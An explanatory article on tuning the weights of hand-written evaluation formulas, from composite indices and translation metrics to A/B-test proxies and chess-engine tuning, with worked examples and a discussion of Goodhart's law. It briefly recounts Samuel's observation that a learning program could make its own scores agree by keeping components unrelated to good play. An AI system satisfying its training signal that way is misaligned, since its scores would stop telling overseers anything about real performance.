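# Automated tuning of hand-designed evaluation formulas, and whether optimising them preserves the quality they measure

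## What is an evaluation formula, and what does tuning it mean?

An evaluation formula is a rule that a person writes to combine several measurements into one score. For example, the Human Development Index ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income. Other examples are the formulas behind university league tables, the functions chess programs use to score positions, metrics such as Meteor that grade machine translations, and the weighted rubrics AI developers use to score a language model's answers during training.

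The writer of a formula must decide how much each measurement counts, and often picks the numbers by hand. A computer can also search for them by trying many values and keeping those that make the score agree best with some outside evidence. Game programmers call this automated tuning, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, it dates back to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the late 1950s.

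### A formula with three components

Suppose a university dean wants to score her lecturers. (The example adapts one by Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a statistical study of such formulas.) She rates publications, teaching and administrative work from 0 to 10 and computes

score = 0.5 × publications + 0.3 × teaching + 0.2 × administration.

The three ratings are the formula's components, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are its weights. If the dean also capped the number of papers that count in one year, the cap would be a parameter, which here means an adjustable constant that is not a weight. Here are four lecturers' scores under the dean's weights and under a slightly different set.

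| Lecturer | Publications | Teaching | Administration | Score (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Score (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from teaching to publications puts A ahead of B, though neither has done anything differently.

The dean wants to know how much each lecturer contributes to the university. No instrument measures this target quality, so her score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists some familiar proxies: clicks for what readers like, pupils' test scores for how well a teacher teaches, and arrests for how much crime occurs.

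To check her proxy, the dean needs evidence from outside the formula. She might ask a panel of senior colleagues, who have read the papers and sat in on the lectures, to rank the four. Their ranking is the criterion. It is probably closer to the target quality than her score is, but it is still not the target quality itself. Thomas and Uminsky retell a medical case in which researchers used a model to find the entries in patients' records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records showed only diagnosed strokes, and a diagnosis requires a patient to go to the doctor and get tested, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

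### Sums, products and gates

The dean's formula is a weighted sum, the most common kind. In a weighted sum, a strong component can make up for a weak one, always at the same rate. If teaching drops by three points, the total score falls by 0.9, and 1.8 extra points for publications make up the loss, however bad the teaching already was.

Other rules for combining scores penalise low values more heavily. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, compares two imaginary countries on four equally weighted components. One country has the values 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 6 on every component. The OECD calculates the average and the geometric mean for each country, and the table adds the results of two more rules.

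| Rule | Country with 21, 1, 1, 1 | Country with 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 2.14 | 6 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.31 | 6 |
| Gate: at least 3 on every component | fail | pass |

The geometric mean multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root. With unequal weights, each value is first raised to the power of its weight. The harmonic mean divides the number of components by the sum of their reciprocals, so small values affect it even more. Both means still let strong components compensate for a weak one, but the weaker that component gets, the more the others must rise to offset a further drop. Both also reward an improvement more when it is made on a weak component. One more point on its weak component raises the lopsided country's geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point gain raises the balanced country's by 4%. Under the average, each country gains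 a quarter of a point.

When a formula has a pass/fail gate, high scores elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes a grade for stock-trading rules that runs on the platform of the company Minerva. The grade rests on five statistical checks and is designed so that four comfortable passes cannot offset one disqualifying failure. A rule can score 80 or more out of 100 only if it passes all five. Above and below that threshold, the margins on the checks still combine into a continuous score, so a formula can use both gates and a sum.

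Another family of methods ignores the size of each lead and counts only which country is ahead. When two countries are compared, the one ahead on a component gets a number of votes equal to that component's weight. The balanced country above beats the lopsided one by three votes to one. But the results can form a cycle. In an example of Condorcet's that the OECD reprints, 60 components put country a ahead of b by 33 to 27, b ahead of c by 42 to 18, and c ahead of a by 35 to 25.

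The right rule for combining components depends on the target quality. Adding them is sound only if the trade-off between any two does not depend on the others. If it does, no choice of weights will make the sum correct. This condition fails for some air pollutants. The OECD cites laboratory work in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects.

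### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights gives the amount of one component that offsets a unit of the other. A weight of 0.5 doesn't mean, as most people assume, that half of the score depends on that component. How much a component affects the ranking depends on both its weight and how much it varies among the things being scored.

Suppose the dean replaces her 0-to-10 ratings with raw counts, weighting papers per year by 0.5 and teaching hours by 0.3. Across the staff, papers have a standard deviation of 2 and teaching hours have one of 20. A typical difference in papers then moves the score by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, while a typical difference in hours moves it by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, six times as much despite the smaller weight.

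Paruolo and colleagues turn this into an exact measure. They ask by what fraction the variance of the score would fall, on average, if one could hold a component fixed. For component *i* of a score *y* the measure is

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)},$$

the variance of the score's average at each value of the component, divided by the score's total variance. When the components are uncorrelated and the formula is a weighted sum, it reduces to

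$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2},$$

with *w* for the weights and *σ* for the standard deviations. For papers and teaching hours this gives 1/37 and 36/37. The dean believes that publications count for more than teaching, and they account for under 3% of the variance.

She can fix this part of the problem by dividing each component by its standard deviation before adding them. Index builders more often rescale each component to run from 0 to 1, but this does not fix the problem, because two components with the same range can still have different standard deviations.

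Correlation between components is harder to remove. Suppose three standardised components, teaching, administration and publications, have equal weights, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 while publications correlate with neither. The variance of the plain sum is 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. Publications have a covariance of 1 with that sum, so their influence is 1²/4.4, or 0.227. Teaching and administration each have a covariance of 1.7 with the sum, because they also correlate with each other, so each has an influence of 1.7²/4.4, or 0.657. (Influences can add up to more than 1 when components are correlated.) Teaching is therefore almost three times as influential as publications, even though their weights are equal.

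The OECD calls the same effect double counting. If two components measure the same underlying thing, that thing gets both their weights. The OECD also warns against dropping a component only because it correlates with another. In an index of firms' readiness for e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but one can still argue that they are different achievements.

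Paruolo and colleagues compared the weights in six published indices with the measured influence of their components. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ran from one ninth for school enrolment to one third for life expectancy, but the measured influences were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. All four components correlate strongly with each other, so each ranks the countries in roughly the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students, the only component meant to capture teaching, had a weight of 0.20 but a 0.09 share of the total influence. The worst case was the Sustainable Society Index, where two groups of components each had a weight of two sevenths. Holding one group constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the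 score, while holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth, because of negative correlations between the groups.

The 2010 Human Development Index did better. It gave equal weight to health, education and income, and their influences were similar, at 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

Paruolo and colleagues show that, in the linear case, exactly one set of weights produces the intended importance, and that these weights need not all be positive. They calculated them for five of the indices. The weights were all positive only for the Sustainable Society Index, where the two groups meant to be equally important needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41. The other four indices each needed at least one negative weight, which would lower a country's score for doing well on something the index is supposed to value.

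Some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017), which offers developers tools for checking what effect their weights have. The warning also applies to weights found by a search. If a search returns weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for two components, those numbers alone don't show which component matters more.

### Tuning the formula

Tuning a formula means changing its weights so that the score agrees better with the criterion. The lecturers, their ratings and the panel's ranking stay the same.

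This needs a measure of agreement, and a common one for rankings is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings on every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If the panel ranks the lecturers C, A, B, D and the dean's original weights rank them C, B, A, D, the rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, A and B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Changing the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 puts A ahead of B and raises tau to 1, which is a small but complete example of tuning.

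*A Scene Detection Complexity Metric for Infrared Small Target Detection* describes a real example that is only slightly larger. Its formula uses six components to score how hard it is to spot a small target in an infrared image. Two statistical methods give different weights for these components, and one parameter between 0 and 1 mixes the two sets. The developers choose the parameter's value based on the rank correlation between the resulting scores and the average performance of seven detection algorithms.

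A tau of 1 on four lecturers is weak evidence that the new weights are better. The panel may have put A ahead of B only because its chairman had just read A's book, in which case the dean's new weights reproduce an accident. This is overfitting, where the search fits peculiarities of the data it has seen and agreement drops on data it has not. To detect it, the dean can keep four other lecturers out of the search as held-out data, then compare their scores with the panel's ranking of them. Suppose the old weights get one of the six new pairs wrong, for a tau of 0.67 again, while the tuned weights get two wrong, for a tau of 0.33. The tuning has made the formula worse, and the dean could not have found this out from the original four lecturers.

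The risk of picking a setting that scored well by chance grows with the number of settings tried. Santoni and colleagues imagine an investor who tests ten thousand settings of a trading rule on ten years of prices and keeps the best. The best of ten thousand results would be high even if they were all pure noise.

### Raising the score without a criterion

Changing the weights just to raise the formula's own score looks like tuning, but it provides no information about the target quality. If the dean put all the weight on publications, lecturer A's score would rise from 6.3 to 8, though nobody's work would have improved and there would be no new outside evidence. The higher score is uninformative because the search for it cannot fail in the way that a search for agreement with a panel can, since there may be no weights that reproduce the panel's order.

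One published method, which index builders call the "benefit of the doubt", comes close to this by giving each country the weights that make it look best against the others. When the OECD applied it to 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, Finland, the United States and Sweden all reached the maximum score of 1, and Norway rose from twelfth under equal weights to fifth. The method is politically useful because no government can complain that other weights would have made it look better, and the weights may indicate each country's priorities. But Norway's higher rank is not evidence that its technology is better than the equal-weight ranking implied.

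*The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* takes a milder approach, searching for the weights that best separate the scored items, within limits that experts set. A formula that separates items well is useful for ranking, but it may separate them by something other than the quality it is meant to measure, and only checking the scores against a criterion could reveal that.

### Optimising against the formula

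Optimising against the formula means keeping the weights fixed and changing or selecting the things being scored so that the score rises. A lecturer who knows the formula can write better papers, or can cut one paper into three. The dean can also hire whichever applicants score highest. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* gives this effect on behaviour as one reason rankings are popular.

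The behaviour may not be what the formula's author hoped for. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states, that grades mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammatical agreement. Randomly generated computer gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words scores well.

This hazard is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had begun targeting monetary quantities that used to track inflation and the relationship had, in most cases, broken down. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997.

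People confuse tuning a formula with optimising against it because both can raise a reported number. When tau rises after tuning, the formula has changed. If a lecturer's score rises while the weights stay fixed, the lecturer may have improved or may just understand the scoring rules better.

The two can also affect each other. If the dean tunes her weights every summer, she fits them to lecturers who spent the year adapting to last summer's weights, and they then adapt again. Samuel's checkers program went through a similar cycle after each move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it played against a stable copy of itself and, after each move, adjusted its weights to bring its quick score for a position closer to the score from a fuller search. The fuller search looked further into the game but applied the same formula to the positions it reached. Each adjustment therefore changed the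 criterion, as well as the moves the program would choose next and so the positions it would learn from.

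## What should the weights be tuned against?

The dean could fit her weights to the panel's ranking because the panel knew things about her staff that her formula did not include. A search over weights is well posed only if it has outside evidence of this kind, and that evidence has to meet three conditions.

It has to exist outside the formula, since a rise in the formula's own score is no evidence of quality.

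The weights have to be tuned against an independent measurement. Suppose the dean hands out her scores before the panel meets, and the panel, short of time, mostly copies them. The search will then return roughly her original weights and a tau near 1. Shared errors do similar damage and are harder to spot. If her teaching ratings and the panel both rely on the same student survey, and students mark down anyone who teaches at 8 a.m., the search will raise the weight on teaching partly because both sets of scores include the same penalty for early classes.

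It also has to cover the cases where she will use the score. If a panel ranks only professors, she learns little from it about how to weight publications for first-year lecturers, who have hardly had time to publish.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Tuning in Personal Search Systems*, faced the coverage problem when tuning Google's search over people's own email and files. Engineers can tune a search engine by replaying old queries under new settings and checking whether the document the user clicked moves up the list. With private mail they generally can't store the queries or the documents, and data donated by volunteers may be limited and biased. Chen and colleagues instead logged the clicks and some of the intermediate numbers the system computes for each document, such as how often a search term occurs in it. In their toy example, the clicked document ranked third of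 four, and changing two parameters moved it to first. They could tune only the parts of the system whose inputs they had logged, but the data came from ordinary searches. The new settings improved search quality on two live systems that handle millions of queries a day.

Weights can be tuned against outcomes such as clicks, game results and subscription renewals, which nobody has to judge. But these outcomes are often late, rare or only loosely related to what is being scored. A game gives only one result for all its moves, and users can click only on documents that the old settings showed them.

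### Ratings, rankings and corrections

When no outcome is available, people can judge the items directly. *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) compares three ways of asking for these judgments.

In a rating task, annotators score how much of a reference translation's meaning survives in the machine's version, from 1 for none to 5 for all. If a long sentence is perfect except for a missing "not", one annotator may choose "most" and another "none". In a 2007 evaluation, pairs of annotators gave the same rating 38% of the time, when chance would have produced 20%. Kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.38 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.23. When annotators judged the same item twice, the kappa between their first and second ratings was only 0.47.

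To rank translations, annotators only have to decide which is better, and in the same evaluation ranking raised kappa to 0.37 between annotators and 0.62 within them. But annotators can't agree on how to rank three translations that differ only in one word, when one gets the word wrong, another drops it and the third leaves it in the foreign language. Disagreement is also a bigger problem for rankings than for ratings. If two annotators rate a translation 2 and 4, the average of 3 is still useful. If one prefers translation A and the other prefers B, every set of weights will match one annotator and contradict the other, so the pair doesn't help choose the weights. Researchers also discard ties, because most metrics can't express them.

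In post-editing, an editor changes the machine's translation as little as possible until it means the same as the reference, and a program counts the edits. The result is called HTER, for human-targeted translation edit rate. Nobody has to score the translation or decide how serious an error is, but the program weights every edit equally, so a missing "not" that reverses the meaning of the sentence adds only as much to HTER as a missing "the".

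To see which of these makes the best criterion, Denkowski and Lavie tuned Meteor-Next, a version of the Meteor metric, to each. Meteor-Next matches words and phrases in the translation with those in the reference. It accepts exact matches, shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases, and each type of match has its own weight. Precision *P* is the weighted share of the translation's words that match, and recall *R* is the same share for the reference. The score is

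$$\text{score} = \left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{\beta}\right)\cdot\frac{P\,R}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R},$$

where *m* is the number of matched words and *c* the number of unbroken chunks they form, so that scrambled word order lowers the score. The constants β and γ set how steeply it does so.

The constant α sets the balance between precision and recall. If one translation has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, and another has these values swapped, they score 0.59 and 0.65 at α = 0.60, ignoring word order. At α = 0.95 they score 0.51 and 0.78, because the score then depends almost entirely on recall.

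The six data sets were ratings from 2008 and 2009, rankings from the same two years, and HTER from two phases of GALE, a DARPA translation programme. For each set, Denkowski and Lavie searched a full grid of settings for the best one, then tested the resulting version on the other five. For ratings and HTER, they measured agreement by the sentence-level correlation between scores and judgements. For rankings, they used the share of pairs that the metric puts in the annotator's order, so 0.62 in those columns corresponds to a tau of 0.24. The HTER correlations are negative because more edits mean a worse translation, but the table omits their minus signs. Italics mark a version's agreement with its own tuning data.

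| Tuned to | Ratings 2008 | Ratings 2009 | Rankings 2008 | Rankings 2009 | HTER phase 2 | HTER phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings 2008 | *0.620* | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.590 |
| Ratings 2009 | 0.612 | *0.630* | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.636 | 0.589 |
| Rankings 2008 | 0.598 | 0.626 | *0.643* | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.573 |
| Rankings 2009 | 0.601 | 0.624 | 0.635 | *0.629* | 0.628 | 0.578 |
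| HTER phase 2 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.632 | 0.615 | *0.640* | 0.596 |
| HTER phase 3 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.638 | *0.600* |

Denkowski and Lavie conclude that HTER transfers best, ratings nearly as well, and rankings inconsistently. HTER was the only criterion for which tuning to one set always produced the best version, or one tied for best, on the other set of the same kind. On the 2008 ratings, the version tuned to phase 2 of HTER beat the one tuned to the 2009 ratings.

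But the six versions differ only slightly, by at most 0.027 on any data set, and Denkowski and Lavie give no confidence intervals. All six beat BLEU, an older metric based on precision, by at least 0.08 wherever a comparison was possible. The choice of formula therefore mattered more here than the choice of judgements used for tuning.

The settings changed much more than the agreement did. Tuning to rankings gave an α of 0.95 one year and 0.75 the next. Many of the competing systems produced nearly identical sentences, so the search heavily penalised the small differences that happened to separate them that year. Tuning to HTER gave 0.65 and 0.60.

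HTER is steady, but the weights tuned against it reproduced one of its flaws. The program that counts edits treats the right word with the wrong ending as a complete substitution, and both HTER versions gave matching stems a weight of only 0.2, while both rating versions gave them the full 1.0. A word-matching formula may agree with HTER more easily partly because another word-matching program computes HTER. If so, HTER is less independent of the formula than a panel of readers would be.

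### Slow outcomes and past experiments

A streaming service wants subscribers who will still be there in six months, but it can't wait six months to judge every change to its recommendations. It relies on A/B tests, which give a change to one random group of users and compare them with another that doesn't get it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about these tests. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

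So services look for a weighted sum of quick measurements, such as clicks and return visits in the first week, that can stand in for the slow outcome. They tune the weights against an archive of past tests for which they have both the quick measurements and the slow outcome.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, set out the estimation problem. Every test has a true effect on the slow outcome and a true effect on each quick metric, but nobody sees either. The service sees estimates, which contain noise because of the luck of which users landed in which group. In a new test it will have only the noisy estimates for the quick metrics. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define the quality of a quick metric as the correlation between its noisy estimate and the true effect on the slow outcome, which works out as

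$$\text{quality}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\xi/v}}.$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two true effects across tests, *v* is the variance of the metric's true effects, and *ξ* is the variance of the noise, which is inversely proportional to the number of users.

Suppose return visits have a *ρ* of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as true variation, while clicks have a *ρ* of 0.5 and only a quarter as much noise as true variation. Return visits then have a quality of 0.9/3, or 0.30, and clicks have 0.45. With a hundred times as many users, return visits rise to 0.87 and clicks only to 0.50. The better metric depends on the size of the test, and so do the best weights. For a weighted sum, Tripuraneni and colleagues choose non-negative weights *w*, adding up to 1, that maximise

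$$\frac{w^{\top}c}{\sqrt{w^{\top}(\Lambda+\Xi)\,w}},$$

where *c* holds the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the slow outcome, Λ holds the covariances of the metrics' true effects with each other, and Ξ holds those of the noise. An investor who wants the best return per unit of risk solves the same problem, and just as she avoids putting all her money into two shares that move together, the solution doesn't give large weights to two metrics that duplicate each other.

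*c* is hard to learn from the archive. If a test group happens to have unusually keen users, they will click more this week and also stay longer, whatever the change did. The noise in the quick metric then correlates with the noise in the slow outcome, which breaks the independence condition. In a synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects correlate at 0.2, the noise correlates at 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the true effects. The raw estimates would then correlate at (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 0.53, making the metric look far better than it is. In their real archive, the noise in many quick metrics correlated with the noise in the slow outcome at about 0.6.

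Sigerson and colleagues describe how reshuffling which users count as treated exposes the problem. After the reshuffle, no test has any true effect, yet strong relationships between metrics still appear across the tests. One remedy is to split each test's users in half at random, then measure the effect on the quick metric in one half and the effect on the slow outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the noise is independent. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead fit a statistical model that separates the variation in true effects from the noise, whose size they can estimate within each test.

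The evaluation used 307 A/B tests from a commercial recommendation system and three quick metrics chosen by experts. The weights were always checked on tests kept out of the fitting. The main score is the number of tests in which the quick metric and the slow outcome both show a significant effect in the same direction, minus the number in which the directions conflict, normalised. The new weighted sum scored 0.67. An older method, which tunes one fixed set of weights directly to this score, reached 0.61. The best single metric also reached 0.61, but it showed a significant effect in only 6% of tests, against 18% for the new weighted sum. These gains are moderate, and the score relies on noisy estimates of the slow outcome because the true effects are unknown.

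Jeunen (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, reports that learned metrics increased statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at the company ShareChat. Power rose by up to 78% when the learned metric replaced the slow outcome and by up to 210% when the two were used together. Jeunen also found that earlier methods overfit, because they made metrics more sensitive on average without necessarily missing fewer real improvements.

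Sometimes the service can measure the outcome it cares about during the test, but only with a lot of noise. For this case, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) adds the outcome itself to the weighted sum. In 15 tests at Netflix, the outcome was plays and the quick metric was clicks. The best weight on clicks was 100% for groups of under about two million users, 52% at five million and about 10% at 25 million. Chou calculates that the blend beats either metric alone at every size in that range, though the calculation uses a model fitted to those same 15 tests.

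In his simulations, a rule based on the quick metric alone also too often approved changes that had no effect on the outcome. Except where the two metrics were perfectly aligned, this error became more frequent as the tests grew, because with more users the rule gets better at detecting a real rise in clicks that does nothing for plays.

The experts Sigerson and colleagues brought together were cautious about elaborate combinations and found it hard to beat the simplest stand-in, the short-run effect on the same outcome. In a study of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Learning weights from experiments alone also takes at least as many long tests as there are components, and many companies have too few.

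The archive may not cover the next test either. Teams stop clearly harmful changes early, so it contains few long records of them. Weights learned from tests of notifications can mislead in tests of ranking. The effect of a change also occasionally reverses over time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

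### A program's own deeper search

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, tuned the weights against a score that the program computed itself through a fuller search. His formula added the piece advantage to a weighted sum of 16 components, which the program picked from a list of 38. If the fuller search gave a higher score than the quick one from the move before, the quick score had presumably been too low, and components that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each component and the sign of the difference between the two scores. It gave the largest weight to the component with the highest correlation and scaled the others to match, using powers of two.

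The fuller search uses the same formula, so it is not fully independent. But it adds information because the rules of checkers determine which moves and captures are possible along the way, and the quality of the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. Samuel argued that if the quick score always equalled the score from the fuller search, the program would in effect be looking ahead to the end of the game.

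He then conceded in a footnote that this argument contains "a logical fallacy". The program might keep only components that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so the quick score and the fuller search would always match, even though the program had learned nothing about checkers.

Samuel gives two reasons for holding the piece-advantage term fixed. First, because the term was always in the formula, the program couldn't make its scores agree by ignoring the game. Second, the term defines the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where players try to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. Samuel says that tests could have revealed the right sign to a programmer who didn't know it, but that the experimenter has to fix it because it is in effect one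 of the instructions telling the machine what to do.

He also checked the program against evidence from outside its own search. It played against its stable copy and against people, and it went through published games by masters. For the published games, he took the number of legal moves that the program rated below the master's move, subtracted the number that it rated above, and divided by the total of the two, which is much like Kendall's tau. After 28 games, the program was approaching the level of a "better-than-average player". But its learning had been erratic, and at least 20 different components had held the largest weight at some point. After he made the adjustments more cautious, learning was much more stable in a second series of games.

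### When there is no criterion

Indexes of human development and university quality are harder to tune. Nobody can observe a country's development separately from things like health, schooling and income, which the index already contains, so there is no final result or deeper search to tune the weights against. The weights reflect how much income the index's author thinks a longer life is worth, and in Samuel's terms they are all part of the instructions.

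The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats weights as value judgements, whichever method produces them. *Chapter 6 Weights*, from the methodology of an index of inclusive growth, agrees and adds that even "unweighted" indicators carry implicit weights. A simple average of 27 indicators, for example, gives a topic with six of them twice the weight of a topic with three.

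Many index builders still prefer to get the weights from the data. One popular method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the components that varies most across the things being scored. Suppose that among the dean's three standardised components, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications. The first principal component then gives teaching and administration equal weights and publications a weight of zero, because publications aren't correlated with the other two, even though the dean thinks they matter most. She could include publications by keeping a second principal component, but their weight would then depend on how much of the variance that component explains, not on what publications are worth to the university. The OECD handbook accepts the method as a correction for overlap between components, but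 not as a measure of their importance.

Supporters of data-driven weights can reasonably point to experts' disagreement about what the weights should be. KEI (2008), a report from the European research project that also helped to fund the OECD handbook, notes that critics use this disagreement to discredit the whole index. Giving each country its own "benefit of the doubt" weights avoids the dispute. The results also don't depend on the units of measurement, so index builders can skip rescaling, another source of arbitrary differences in rank.

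But if the dean applied the method to her four lecturers without further limits, B would get the maximum score of 1 for the best teaching, C for the most publications and D for the most administration. Lecturer A, who is second to C on publications, would get 8/9, or 0.89, and finish last. The panel had ranked A second and D last. Judging each lecturer on their best criterion is a value judgement that this panel evidently didn't share.

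An index builder could instead choose an outcome, such as average life satisfaction, as the criterion and fit the weights to it. The search would then be well posed, but someone would have to decide that life satisfaction is what development means. Anyone who disagreed would have no more reason to accept the fitted weights than weights set by hand.

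## How does an automated search find the weights?

The dean could try every combination of her three weights in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the highest tau. Because the weights add up to 1, there are only 66 combinations. But the number grows exponentially with the number of weights, and ten values for each of 400 weights would give 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. A search over that many weights can only measure agreement at or near the current setting, move in a direction that seems to improve agreement, and repeat.

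### Fitting a chess formula to game results

A chess program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it needs a formula to score the positions where it stops. A hand-written formula adds up weighted scores for material, pawn structure, king safety and many smaller components, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Peter Österlund tuned about 400 such weights in his program Texel. He described the procedure in January 2014 in Tom Likens's forum thread *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, and chess programmers now call it Texel's tuning method.

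Österlund used 64,000 fast games between versions of Texel, in which each player had about one second plus 0.08 seconds per move. He had already played them to test earlier changes, so collecting the data required no new games. He extracted every position except those from the opening book and those where the program had found a forced mate, which left about 8.8 million, or roughly 140 per game. The criterion for each position is the result *R* of its game: 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won.

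For each position, Texel runs a quiescence search, which plays out pending captures so that the formula doesn't score a position halfway through an exchange of queens. This gives a score *q* in centipawns from White's side. To compare it with a game result, Österlund converts it to an expected result with a logistic curve,

$$s(q)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-Kq/400}}.$$

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and large leads approach 1 without reaching it. The search then minimises the mean squared error over all *N* positions,

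$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R_i-s(q_i)\big)^2.$$

The constant *K* sets how steep the curve is. Österlund chose the value that minimised *E* under Texel's existing weights, 1.13, and then kept it fixed. If *K* could change during the search, no single set of weights would be best, since doubling every weight and halving *K* gives the same predictions. Another programmer got a *K* of −0.028, and Österlund replied, as petero2 in *Why computing K that minimizes the sigmoid func. value*, that he would expect roughly 0.5 to 2 when a pawn is worth about 100. A negative *K* would mean that higher scores went with more losses.

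The code in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* raises the first weight by 1 and recomputes *E*. If *E* falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the original weight minus 1, and if that doesn't lower *E* either, it restores the original weight. It then does the same for each remaining weight and stops once a full pass changes no weights.

Suppose a formula has two components, the lead in pawns (weight 100) and the bishop pair (weight 30), which means having both bishops when the opponent doesn't. The weights are to be fitted to three positions. In A, White is a pawn up and went on to win. In B, pawns are level, White has the bishop pair, and White went on to win. In C, White is a pawn up but Black has the bishop pair, and Black went on to win. The table shows the expected results under each pair of weights. The weights change in steps of 10 instead of 1 to make the effect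 visible.

| Position | Result | Weights 100, 30 | Weights 110, 30 | Weights 90, 30 | Weights 90, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| B | 1 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.565 |
| C | 0 | 0.612 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.581 |
| *E* | | 0.2319 | 0.2350 | 0.2291 | 0.2182 |

At the starting weights, position C scores 100 − 30 = 70 centipawns, which the curve converts to a predicted result of 0.612. White lost, which counts as 0, so C contributes a squared error of 0.374. Raising the pawn weight to 110 improves the prediction for A but worsens the one for C by more, so *E* rises. Lowering it to 90 reduces *E*, so the search keeps 90. It then raises the bishop pair to 40, which improves the predictions for both B and C, and returns to the pawn weight for the next pass.

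With only these three positions, the weights would keep growing until they hit whatever limit the program sets, because a very large pawn weight and a much larger bishop-pair weight would predict all three results almost perfectly. With millions of positions, many results don't fit such extreme weights. Positions from the same game share one result, so they aren't independent evidence, but Österlund argued that 64,000 separate games were more than enough to estimate 400 weights.

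The search can stop at a local minimum, where no single change helps even though better weights exist elsewhere. On a 16-core computer, Österlund needed about 25 minutes to measure how *E* responds to each of the 400 weights, and he could usually reach a local minimum within six hours.

Grant, in *Evaluation & Tuning in Chess Engines* (2020), describes a version for formulas that are weighted sums, or close to it, which calculates the slopes instead of testing one weight at a time. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of component *j* in position *i*, and *sᵢ* is the expected result, the slope of the squared error is

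$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_j}=-\frac{2K\ln 10}{400\,N}\sum_i (R_i-s_i)\,s_i(1-s_i)\,x_{ij}.$$

One pass through the positions gives the slopes for all the weights. A weight should go up if positions with more of its component tend to end better than the formula predicted.

### Where Texel's gains came from

Österlund measured each improvement over 32,000 games. Chess programmers express such gains in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.

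| Change | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Opened most of the weights to the search | 24.6 |
| Opened more weights, in three stages | 4.0, 5.8 and 2.8 |
| Took new positions from the latest games | 12.8 |
| Stopped removing noisy positions | 39.4 |
| Gave the queen separate tables of square values for middlegame and endgame | 10.2 |
| Total | 99.6 |

The smallest of these gains are close to the margin of error even with that many games. Österlund didn't know whether the total gain was so large because the method was good or because Texel's old weights were unusually bad, and he didn't expect to repeat it.

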